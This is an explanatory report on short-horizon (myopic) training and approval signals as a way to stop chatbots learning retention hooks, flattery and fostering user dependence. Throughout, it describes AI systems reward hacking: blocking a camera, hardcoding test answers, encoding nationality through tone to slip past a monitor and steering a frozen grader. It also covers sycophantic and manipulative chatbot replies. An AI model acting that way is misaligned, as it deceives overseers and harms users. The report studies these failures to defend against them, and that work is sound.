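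Rewards beyond the M-step window can still influence the current step indirectly. Scoring a reply requires an assumption about how the chatbot will behave over the next M steps, and the same training gave that later behaviour credit for rewards further on. Farquhar and colleagues say the effect is hard to predict but probably milder than optimizing for those rewards directly.

A longer window doesn't always bring more reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points, while an agent that considers two takes a worse path and earns −91. They also point out that a short-sighted agent can stumble into a long hack if the first move happens to bring immediate reward. Flattery in the worked example works this way.

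In the camera task, a longer window generally made the agent more likely to complete the task and more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer window to perform well, but there was still a length that gave good results without reward hacking. The longest safe window increased with the number of boxes needed to block the camera, which the researchers varied from one to three.

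This leaves little room to count later outcomes for retention, because the hook is a very simple hack that needs only one unresolved ending and one return visit. Counting a single later session can therefore be enough to favour it. A developer could count several later replies within a conversation without rewarding the return visit, but would have to stop before the next conversation begins.

### How much behaviour to put in one step

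The window is measured in steps, so its effect depends on how long a step is. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as long as the overseer can judge accurately, but much shorter than the system would need to do unacceptable harm within one step. For a chatbot, the obvious choices are one reply, one conversation or a user's whole history with the product.

A short horizon has no effect if each step is a user's whole history. Suppose the company scores each history by adding up its session ratings. In the first version of the example, users of the finishing chatbot average two sessions at 0.9, for a total of 1.8, and users of the hooking chatbot average five at 0.8, for a total of 4. Training with a discount of 0 between steps still favours the hooking chatbot, because every return visit is now inside the step.

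A horizon of one conversation is more plausible. It gives the chatbot no credit for the user's next visit, and an overseer can read the whole exchange before judging it. But the chatbot can still learn tactics that unfold over several turns. It might draw out a worry early on and soothe it just before the user leaves a rating. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a series of exchanges is harder to evaluate than a single action of similar length, because each action can depend on the response to the one before. The overseer sees only how the user actually answered, and has to guess what the chatbot would have done if the user had answered differently.

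Research on political persuasion gives some idea of how much a chatbot can influence someone in one conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

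If each conversation were one step, training would give no credit for the slow campaign's later effects, but the openly persuasive conversation, which was far more powerful, would fit within a single step. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, since the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up while the open one argued directly. Velez and colleagues also stress that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But users seeking personal advice often start such conversations themselves, for example by asking whether to quit their job, which invites the chatbot to argue for an answer.

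Current chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people, even over a single conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the two in almost 19,000 conversations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). AI systems beat championship debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length. Capping the length of replies might therefore reduce how much a chatbot can influence a user in one step.

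Moving from conversations to single replies would also reduce a chatbot's influence on users, though perhaps not by much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations changed people's opinions on British political issues more than a single written message, by 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. One message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A step can therefore influence a user long after it ends, even when training gives no credit for its later effects.

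These studies measured opinions, and dependence may develop differently. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew over several weeks. If attachment usually builds this slowly, treating each conversation as one training step would already remove much of the reward for fostering it, but would do little against persuasion.

Making each reply a separate step also removes the credit for drawing out the conversation, unless the reward for the reply includes the user's next message, as Chai's did. But a good question whose value appears three turns later then earns credit only if the overseer recognizes that value when judging it.

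An overseer judging a single reply can still consider the user's history, because approval depends on the situation as well as the action, and a chatbot's situation can include everything the user has said before. The overseer could see, for example, that the user has asked for help with the same argument with their partner five times this week, and approve of a reply that suggests talking to the partner directly. The chatbot still gets no credit for prolonging that history.

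### Hacks that fit inside one step

A single reply can flatter the user, so MONA cannot solve sycophancy, however short the step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with methods that help overseers judge individual actions. Their coding task had a similar problem. In the second step, the model could write a program that recognized each test input and returned the stored answer. MONA does nothing to discourage this because it requires no preparation in the first step. The penalty for long programs makes it less attractive, but the researchers had to add that penalty to the reward separately.

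The sober answer won in the worked example because the overseer recognized the flattery and marked it down. If the overseer had been as charmed as the user and given both answers +0.1, the flattering answer would have won 1.0 to 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than those spread over many steps. That is plausible for a program full of stored answers, which any programmer can spot, but experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that flattery is harder to recognize. An overseer who isn't the one being praised may judge the flattery more soberly, but the objective doesn't ensure this.

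## How to build the approval signal

A developer who relies on an overseer to catch flattery has to decide who gives the approval, what they know when they give it and what they are predicting. A bad choice can bring back the incentives that short-horizon training removed.

### Approval-directed agents

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a forerunner of MONA's approval in the "approval-directed agents" that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. It receives no reward for how the action turns out. In chess, it would play the move its overseer considers best, even if it could see a better one.

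The agent acts only when an action looks good both to itself and to the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits what it can do. Christiano hoped that, in return, its mistakes would be milder. Careless ratings lead to careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against the people trying to correct it. With MONA, if a bored overseer gave every reply the same score, the chatbot would be trained only on single-turn ratings.

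The rating scale matters too. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the agent will cross, because crossing is the best action 99 times out of 100. The overseer needs a scale that rates crossing a bridge that collapses far lower than taking an unnecessary detour.

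A chatbot's overseer has the same problem when the harm falls on a few users. Suppose an affectionate reply slightly benefits 98 of every 100 people who send a certain message and deepens the dependence of the other two, and the chatbot can't tell them apart. A neutral reply would score 0 for everyone. If the overseer scores each benefit +0.1, the affectionate reply has the higher average unless each harm scores −4.9 or lower. On a scale from −1 to 1, it has the higher average even if the overseer gives each harm the lowest score.

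### From forecasts to real outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Approval depends more on what happens after the action in the methods further down the list. The table applies each method to the user who wants to quit their job and trade shares.

| | How the overseer arrives at the approval | What this could mean for the would-be trader |
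|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | A financial counsellor asks whether the reply would help them advise the user from here on |
| 2 | Forecasts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The counsellor estimates how the user will fare if the chatbot keeps advising them |
| 3 | Asks a stronger forecaster | A research team or a prediction market makes the estimate |
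| 4 | Finishes the task in a simulator and sees the result | The counsellor takes over the conversation with a simulated user |
| 5 | Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The chatbot advises the simulated user for a month |
| 6 | Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The company waits a month and credits the reply with what the real user did |

The first method is restrictive, because the counsellor would reject good advice that they couldn't have followed up themselves. The second is less restrictive, because people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have made or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

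A stronger forecaster lets the chatbot give advice beyond the overseer's own expertise, but the overseer then has to trust the forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues worry about traders in a prediction market who spot a hack and bet on its success without mentioning it. If traders are betting on how satisfied the user will be next month, those who know that flattery satisfies people will put a high price on the flattering reply.

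The fourth method puts a person in control, but the reply can still influence what that person does. The hooking reply to the would-be trader proposed a daily check-in. A counsellor who takes over the conversation might follow through on it out of politeness, without noticing that this completes the hook by bringing the simulated user back every day.

With a perfect simulator, the fifth method gives the same incentives as ordinary training, so any protection comes from what the simulator leaves out. If simulated users never become attached, for instance, the chatbot isn't rewarded for encouraging attachment. A developer who scores the simulation by return visits would lose this protection by making the simulated users more realistic.

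The sixth method is equivalent to ordinary long-horizon training. In the first version of the worked example, users rate the finishing style 0.9 and the hook 0.8. Suppose approval equals the discounted value of the later sessions that actually follow, at a discount factor of 0.9. The finishing style then gets an approval of 0.74 and the hook gets 2.06. Adding the current ratings gives 1.64 and 2.86, the same values as ordinary long-horizon training. A company that trains its approver on users' real return dates would in effect be training for retention.

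The list ranks ways for the overseer to learn about the future, but it doesn't specify which outcomes they should care about. A company could use the second method and ask its overseers to predict how likely each user is to come back. A perceptive overseer would then approve responses that hook users, even though nobody had observed an outcome. To guard against dependence, the overseer has to forecast something closer to the user's benefit.

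### How a frozen model brought hacking back

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the outcome-based methods on their loan task, where a language model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. They invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

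Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. The model presented a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about those of an otherwise identical English applicant. MONA avoided this when another language model's rating of the rewritten text served as approval.

The researchers then replaced the rater with a frozen model, which no longer learns and so could not learn to cooperate with the model in training. The frozen model read the rewritten text and made the loan decision, and the success of that decision became the approval. The horizon was still one step. Even so, the model in training soon found a tone that led the frozen model to take nationality into account. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the decisions changed.

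The chatbot equivalent would be to have a frozen copy of the chatbot continue each conversation with a simulated user, and to approve replies that led to a good score. If a reply ended on a cliffhanger, the frozen copy would return to the unfinished topic in the next conversation. If return visits raised the score, the cliffhanger would get credit for them even though training counted only one step.

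### Approval learned from examples

Most developers would have to train an approver on examples, since nobody can calculate perfect approval for a conversation. Heath tried this in the camera task with two simple classifiers that took the agent's position and move as input. One estimated how likely the agent was to do what the designers intended, and the other estimated how likely it was to block the camera and score twice. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

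In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it mostly failed at the task. It did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared to 99.9 percent with perfect approval.

Heath interprets the absence of hacking cautiously. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. The approval may also have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training could lead to either competence or hacking. In the loan task, the agent under ordinary training first found a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps and only later found a better one that depended on both, so a short test can miss more elaborate hacks.

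Heath's approver also had examples of the hack to learn from, so the experiment doesn't test MONA's main attraction, protection against strategies the overseer has never thought of. A company that built an approver to guard against dependence in the same way would need examples of replies that encourage it, and would have to decide who labels them.

The low success rate is less worrying for chatbots, because the camera agent started with no skills. A language model can already answer questions before this kind of training begins, so weak approval would probably leave it about as helpful as before, with any bad habits it already had.

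### Whether to show raters the consequences

An overseer who can't see outcomes has to guess what a reply will lead to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) treats this guess as the weak point because the chatbot can influence it. For example, if the chatbot tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper expects to enjoy it and rates the chatbot highly. The paper's method simulates what happens next and shows it to the rater before asking for a rating.

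They trained small Llama models to advise simulated users on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products, but the user had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the user. It chose one product or none, and compared the service it received with the service in another conversation. In one version it made this comparison straight after choosing, and in the other it first learned whether the product met its requirement.

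In one study, training a chatbot on immediate judgements raised satisfaction but reduced the real value of users' choices to below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training it on judgements made in hindsight raised both satisfaction and real value.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. The researchers scored each choice from 1 (the cheapest suitable product) to −1 (an unsuitable product), with 0 for buying nothing.

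| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. On-the-spot ratings missed a difference that hindsight made obvious.

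The effect on flattery was much smaller. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate judgements raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight lowered it to 0.667. The shopping results are good evidence that training on hindsight reduces false claims, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop a chatbot from telling users that they were right in an argument.

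Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can address sycophancy, which is single-step reward hacking, but warn that it can lead to multi-step reward hacking, citing their frozen-model test as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to keep relying on the overseer's foresight and address single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging each action.

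The results of the two experiments can both be right because the chatbots could influence different things. A shopping chatbot can't change a television's resolution, and the interaction ends with one purchase, so it has little to prepare in advance. In the loan task, the outcome depended on a second model that read the first one's words and reacted to their tone. Neither experiment included returning users.

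Dependence is more like the loan task, because the outcome depends on a person whom the chatbot's words have changed. In their mathematical argument, Liang and colleagues use fixed preferences to value an outcome by the state of the world and the user's actions. This works for a television, but much of the harm in dependence is a change in the user, which this measure can miss.

Hindsight would probably help the would-be trader, because a rater who saw six months of simulated losses would rate the flattering reply lower. But if the simulation showed someone growing attached to a warm companion chatbot, it could end with that person rating the chatbot very highly. Liang and colleagues expect that situations that unfold over a long time will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

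A developer might let the overseer read the rest of the conversation before judging each reply, which is a milder form of hindsight. This is sometimes useful, since it can be hard to tell whether an email was well judged until the answer arrives. But suppose the chatbot spends four replies building up to an emotional moment, and after the fifth the user says that nobody has ever understood them so well. An impressed overseer might rate all five replies higher, which is what ordinary training would have done by passing credit back to the earlier replies.

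### What the approver should see

An approver that checks replies for the risk of dependence should see the conversation up to and including the reply, but not the user's answer, rating or next visit. It also needs the user's history, so the developer can give it the same memories and earlier conversations the chatbot has.

Any forecast draws on past outcomes to some extent. An annotator who has read the farewell experiments knows that a curiosity hook keeps people talking without adding to their enjoyment, and can mark it down. An annotator who has spent years looking at retention charts may have learned that cliffhangers keep users talking, and mark the same hook up. Both would be forecasting without seeing what this user did next, but their ratings would teach the chatbot opposite habits.

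Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the system could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer judges it, but they add that this makes single-step hacking more likely. The risk is considerable for a chatbot, because current models are more persuasive than skilled people and could argue for a clingy reply as well as a sound one.

### What the approver should ask

Companies already publish some of the criteria. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. One is human agency, which means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

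*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. Here "approval" means the user's own reaction, which MONA would treat as part of the immediate reward. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond if they had relevant information, saw consequences they had overlooked or had more time to think. For example, the model can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it.

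The same passage warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI asks the model to help people reflect, without treating its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If a user asked for help with the same argument for the fifth time in a week, an approver following this guidance would favour a reply that helped and mentioned the pattern, and would mark down one that refused because the user had asked too often.

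Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on a similar test, accepting reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. An approver can't observe that reflection, so it needs questions that it can answer from the conversation:

- Does the reply give the user what they came for, or does it hold something back for next time?
- When the user faces a personal decision, does the reply help them make it or make it for them?
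- Does the reply encourage the user to rely on the chatbot in place of other people?
- If the chatbot answered this way every time for three months, would the user find it easier or harder to manage without it?

The last question matters because dependence can build up too slowly to see in a single reply. If the 6-point gap in separation distress that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured had grown evenly over 20 conversations, each would have added only 0.3 points. No rater would notice a change that small, but a rater can imagine the same reply repeated sixty times.

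Asking about repetition also helps to distinguish unresolved endings that hook users from a demanding language tutor's drills. Both bring people back, but over three months the drills should reduce the student's need for help, while the unresolved endings teach the user nothing.

These criteria still leave difficult cases. Talking to a chatbot may give a user with few friends the confidence to meet people, but the approver would have to guess whether that is happening. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. An approver trained only on such examples wouldn't learn this either.

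Another difficulty is that users can override some of the rules. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as "defaults", and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override any principle the document places at the user level. A company would have to decide whether someone who asks for a possessive companion should get one. If the approver always respects such requests, it will fail to protect some of the people it should.

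Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow these specifications, cites the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic despite OpenAI's rule against it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. An approver would make following the rules part of the training reward, so the chatbot would receive a lower reward for breaking them.

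Some safeguards work outside the reward. In *updating model spec with teen protections*, OpenAI describes reminders to take a break during long sessions. These reminders can interrupt a session, but they don't change which replies the chatbot learns to give, and someone who opens the app for two minutes before every decision may never see one.

### Users, annotators and model graders

Users know things that no outside judge does, such as whether they chatted for longer than they intended. But they are poor judges of flattery, and a user who is already attached to the chatbot may approve of whatever deepened the attachment. Users' answers are most useful on questions of fact, such as whether they got what they came for. The approver could use those answers to learn which kinds of reply tend to help, as long as its approval of a reply never depended on how the user who received it later reacted.

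Trained annotators have the advantage that the chatbot isn't flattering them. They can also learn to look for specific tactics, and some have relevant expertise. OpenAI, for example, already has a network of physicians who help evaluate how its models behave. But annotators know only what the user has typed. To notice a pattern over several weeks, they would have to read a lot of the user's private conversations, which is slow and intrusive. Few companies could do this for more than a small sample.

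A model grader can read every reply alongside months of history. Farquhar and colleagues suggest variants of "constitutional AI", in which a model judges replies against written principles, and the criteria above would fit that format. But training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the grader overlooks, as happened when Williams, Carroll and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter their training data.

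It is probably most practical to have annotators judge a sample of replies, train a grader on their judgements, and keep sending the annotators the replies that the grader scores highest. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so grading mistakes there do the most damage. Users' ratings would remain part of the immediate reward, so the approval signal has to outweigh them when users rate flattery highly.

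### Testing the approver before using it

Before any chatbot learns from an approver, a developer can test the approver on cases where the better reply is already known. For example, De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps that replied manipulatively when users said goodbye. The developer could pair each of those replies with a neutral farewell and count how often the approver prefers the neutral one, compared with the half expected from guessing.

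The curiosity hook is the hardest of these cases because an approver that had only learned to predict annoyance would reject the guilt and grabbing tactics but approve the hook. A developer should report the score for each tactic separately, because a good average could hide a failure on the hook.

Another test could reuse the prompts that Sharma, McCain and colleagues used to elicit disempowering replies. The developer would have the approver pick the best reply to each prompt from progressively larger sets. If the approver accounts for dependence, the share of disempowering replies among its picks should fall as the sets grow. If the share stays flat, as it roughly did with the reward model those researchers tested, the approver isn't selecting against such replies. If it rises, training on the approval would make the chatbot worse.

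## How retention gets back into a short-horizon pipeline

A developer can train every reply on its immediate reward and a well-tested approval signal and still end up selecting a chatbot for retention. Retention can affect how the developer chooses the reward, collects the ratings, compares the finished versions and decides which one users get. The discount factor doesn't control any of those decisions. Memory and notifications can also carry a chatbot's influence from one session to the next.

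| Route | How retention gets in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release selection | The company ships the version that brings most people back | Documented at OpenAI, though it is unclear how much return visits counted |
| Choice of signal | The company picks a quick reward because it predicts retention | Documented at Meta, but the effect on dependence is unknown |
| Data volume | People who return more often supply more ratings | Inferred |
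| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions shape later ones | OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases; the link to retention is inferred |
| Proactive contact | The company scores a message by whether the user opens the app | Inferred |
| The rater | Attached users approve of more | Inferred, and the evidence is mixed |
| The model | The chatbot looks further ahead than its training does | Documented in other tasks, inferred for retention |

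### Choosing which version to release

Before a release, companies often run an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. A company that ships the version with the most return visits selects for whatever caused those visits, even if training never rewarded a reply for bringing users back. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments restored a long horizon in the same way, by copying the learners that scored best.

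OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented example. OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. As it usually does, the company had combined several changes that it first tested separately, including changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

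The candidate update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could check this impression. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

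The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the chatbot was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details that OpenAI's post leaves out, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*. They report that by April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick at the company. Engineers had made many candidates for the update, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one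 version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. The reporters write that performance metrics outweighed the team's impression.

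Both accounts say OpenAI gave too much weight to what users liked. They differ on return visits, which OpenAI's post doesn't mention unless "usage patterns" includes them. Neither account suggests that OpenAI used return visits as a training reward. As far as anyone outside the company knows, OpenAI trained on quick reactions to single replies and considered return visits only when it compared candidates. HH might have won without them, because users also preferred its replies.

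OpenAI described the rollback as a return to a version with more balanced responses. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, from late March, and count it among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback restores the previously chosen version, which may have been chosen for similar reasons.

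In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal by attracting new users, so it isn't strictly a retention target. But getting existing users to return on more days would also count towards it, whether they wanted help with a spreadsheet or had become dependent on the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that the goal changed how OpenAI trained or chose its models.

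They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but they don't show that selecting for return visits caused it.

### How much dependence selection can add

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a company's candidates vary in how often they bring people back and in how much dependence they cause, and that both follow a normal distribution across candidates. If the company picks the best of ten on return visits, the winner will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on that measure. If the correlation between return and dependence is 0.5, the winner's expected dependence is

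0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77

standard deviations above the mean. The company never looked at dependence and gets it as a side effect. Comparing more candidates makes the effect larger:

| Candidates compared | Winner's return rate (standard deviations above the mean) | Winner's dependence, at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

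The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has published a figure for it across versions of a chatbot. The standard deviations measure differences between the candidates, so if all ten versions cause nearly the same dependence, 0.77 standard deviations is too little to matter. If chance accounts for half the variation in return rates measured in an A/B test, the winner's expected dependence falls to 0.54 standard deviations above average.

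Repeated selection could greatly increase dependence even if each update looked minor. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If a company picks the best of ten candidates each time, and each new batch varies around the last winner as widely as the first batch did, five rounds would add almost four standard deviations of dependence.

The remedy is to check for dependence before anyone looks at the return rates. If the company could measure dependence perfectly, dropped the worse half of its ten candidates, and then chose the one with the most return visits from the remaining five, the winner would be about half a standard deviation below the original average on dependence. OpenAI's engineers already filtered candidates on intelligence and safety first, but the filter had no measure of sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add one and to block launches over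 behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

A sycophancy test won't necessarily catch dependence, which can grow out of warmth or unfinished conversations without any flattery. Dependence also takes longer to appear than most companies want to run an A/B test. In the meantime, a company could have the approver score each candidate model's replies, and check return rates only for a sudden collapse, which would suggest something has broken.

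### A quick signal that stands in for retention

Even a reward that arrives within seconds can bring retention back into training if the company chose it because it predicts return visits, as Meta partly did with hearts.

Suppose that people return to a chatbot for two unrelated reasons, usefulness and attachment, which contribute equally. The company is considering three signals: one that measures usefulness, one that measures attachment, and one that rises with both. The first two each have a correlation of 0.71 with return visits, so the company can't use retention to tell which is healthier. The mixed signal has a correlation of 1, because it contains everything that brings people back. A company that chooses the best predictor of retention will therefore choose the mixed signal, which includes attachment.

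Retention can also enter through the weights on different rewards. OpenAI says that the set of reward signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour, and that it is always experimenting with new signals. If a company tries several weights for thumbs-up ratings and keeps the one that produces the highest return rate, that weight will reflect how well training on the ratings brings users back. Nobody outside these companies knows how often they do this.

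A company can avoid the problem by using a survey instead of retention to choose its signals. It could ask a random sample of users whether they got what they needed, whether they regret the time they spent, and whether they have tried to cut down, then look for signals that predict the first answer but not the other two. In the example, the usefulness signal is uncorrelated with attachment, while the mixed signal has a correlation of 0.71 with it, so the company could tell them apart with the survey but not with retention.

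### Frequent users supply most of the ratings

Every return visit gives the user another chance to rate the chatbot. If each rating counts equally in training, frequent users have more influence over what the chatbot learns.

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot. Ten are attached to it and rate 40 replies each, while the other 90 rate two each. The attached users supply 400 ratings and everyone else supplies 180, so a tenth of the users provide 69 percent of the data. If the chatbot becomes stickier and the number of attached users doubles to 20, their share rises to 83 percent. The next round of training then depends even more on what attached users like.

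This could change which style scores higher. Suppose attached users rate flattering replies 0.9 on average and sober ones 0.5, while other users rate flattering replies 0.5 and sober ones 0.7.

| | Flattering replies | Sober replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ratings | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Average over users | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Nine users in ten prefer the sober replies, but a reward model that learns from the pooled ratings will favour flattery.

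The developer can solve this part of the problem by dividing the weight of each rating by the number of ratings that user gave. Every user then has the same total weight, and the attached users fall back to 10 percent of the total. The data become less precise, because a few ratings from occasional users now carry most of the weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 580 ratings become about as informative as 221 equally weighted ones. A looser rule, keeping at most five ratings per person, would leave the attached users with 22 percent.

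Equal weights don't account for users who have left. If some users quit in the first week because they found the chatbot cloying, the ratings from day 30 come only from those who didn't mind. A developer could correct for this by keeping early ratings from everyone who signed up, including those who quit. Equal weights also can't stop a chatbot from singling out a small group of users, as the simulated therapist trained by Williams and colleagues did.

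No company has published what share of its ratings comes from attached users, so this route remains an inference. But uneven use is well established, and Phang and colleagues found it in emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

### Memory and messages between sessions

Many chatbots keep notes about a user from one session to the next. Suppose someone mentions on Monday that Sundays are lonely, and the chatbot saves this. The next Sunday it opens by asking how they are coping, and the user gives the reply a heart. Short-horizon training credits that heart entirely to Sunday's reply, and not to Monday's. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to use whatever attachment and private detail it finds in its notes, even though it was never rewarded for collecting them.

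The horizon can become longer still if the developer trains the part of the system that writes the notes. A note only helps in later sessions, so the obvious reward is how well those sessions go. If a session that never happens counts as zero, the system gets a reward for bringing the user back.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. In China, the operators of the chatbots Doubao and Qwen announced that they would withdraw custom "agents", many of them built by users, on 15 July 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. Doubao's operator described this as a product adjustment. In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, linked the withdrawal to the agents' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which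 Sang believes can sustain an emotional relationship and make users feel that they are talking to a real person. Sang's comments are an expert's interpretation and do not measure how memory affects users.

Messages that the chatbot sends first are a more direct route. If the company treats such a message as a step, the most natural immediate reward is whether the user opens the app. In an invented example, a reminder that the user asked for brings back 20 people in 100, and "I've been thinking about what you told me" brings back 35. Even training with a discount of 0 will favour the second message, because the return visit is the immediate reward. No company appears to have published how it trains such messages. The Washington Legislature considered a bill that listed prompting a user to return for emotional support or companionship among "manipulative engagement techniques".

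A developer can have the approver judge each memory note when the chatbot writes it, and ask whether the user would expect the chatbot to keep it. The simplest safeguard for messages is to send only those the user has requested and never reward the chatbot for getting them opened. The developer can also run the same conversations with memory on and off. If the replies become more flattering or possessive with memory on, the notes are part of the cause.

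### When the rater is attached

Earlier sessions can also affect today's ratings by changing the rater. After months of warm conversation, someone may approve of possessive replies they would once have found strange.

The reaction to GPT-5 somewhat supports this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman was ready to accommodate them, and OpenAI let customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". The people who complained were not a random sample, and some may have had other reasons to prefer the old model. But their complaints affected the product without going through a reward model.

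In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell slightly as attachment grew. Attachment doesn't always lead people to rate a chatbot more generously, and it may show up in how upset they are at losing the chatbot before it shows up in their ratings.

Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to a warm or a neutral chatbot for a month, then asking both groups to rate the same replies from a chatbot they hadn't used. If the warm group rated clingy replies higher, the earlier chatbot would have changed their standards. Until someone does this, a cautious developer can leave judgements of warmth to annotators.

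### Foresight in the model itself

Short-horizon training limits what the developer rewards, but it does not necessarily limit what the model's reasoning covers. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this argument in a 2020 critique of myopic training.

Ngo starts with an overseer who accurately scores each action on all its later consequences. An agent trained on those scores with a discount factor of 0 has to work out which action has the best consequences, as does an agent trained in the ordinary way on the consequences themselves. The same kind of thinking earns both agents a high reward, so the first may learn to plan ahead as the second does.

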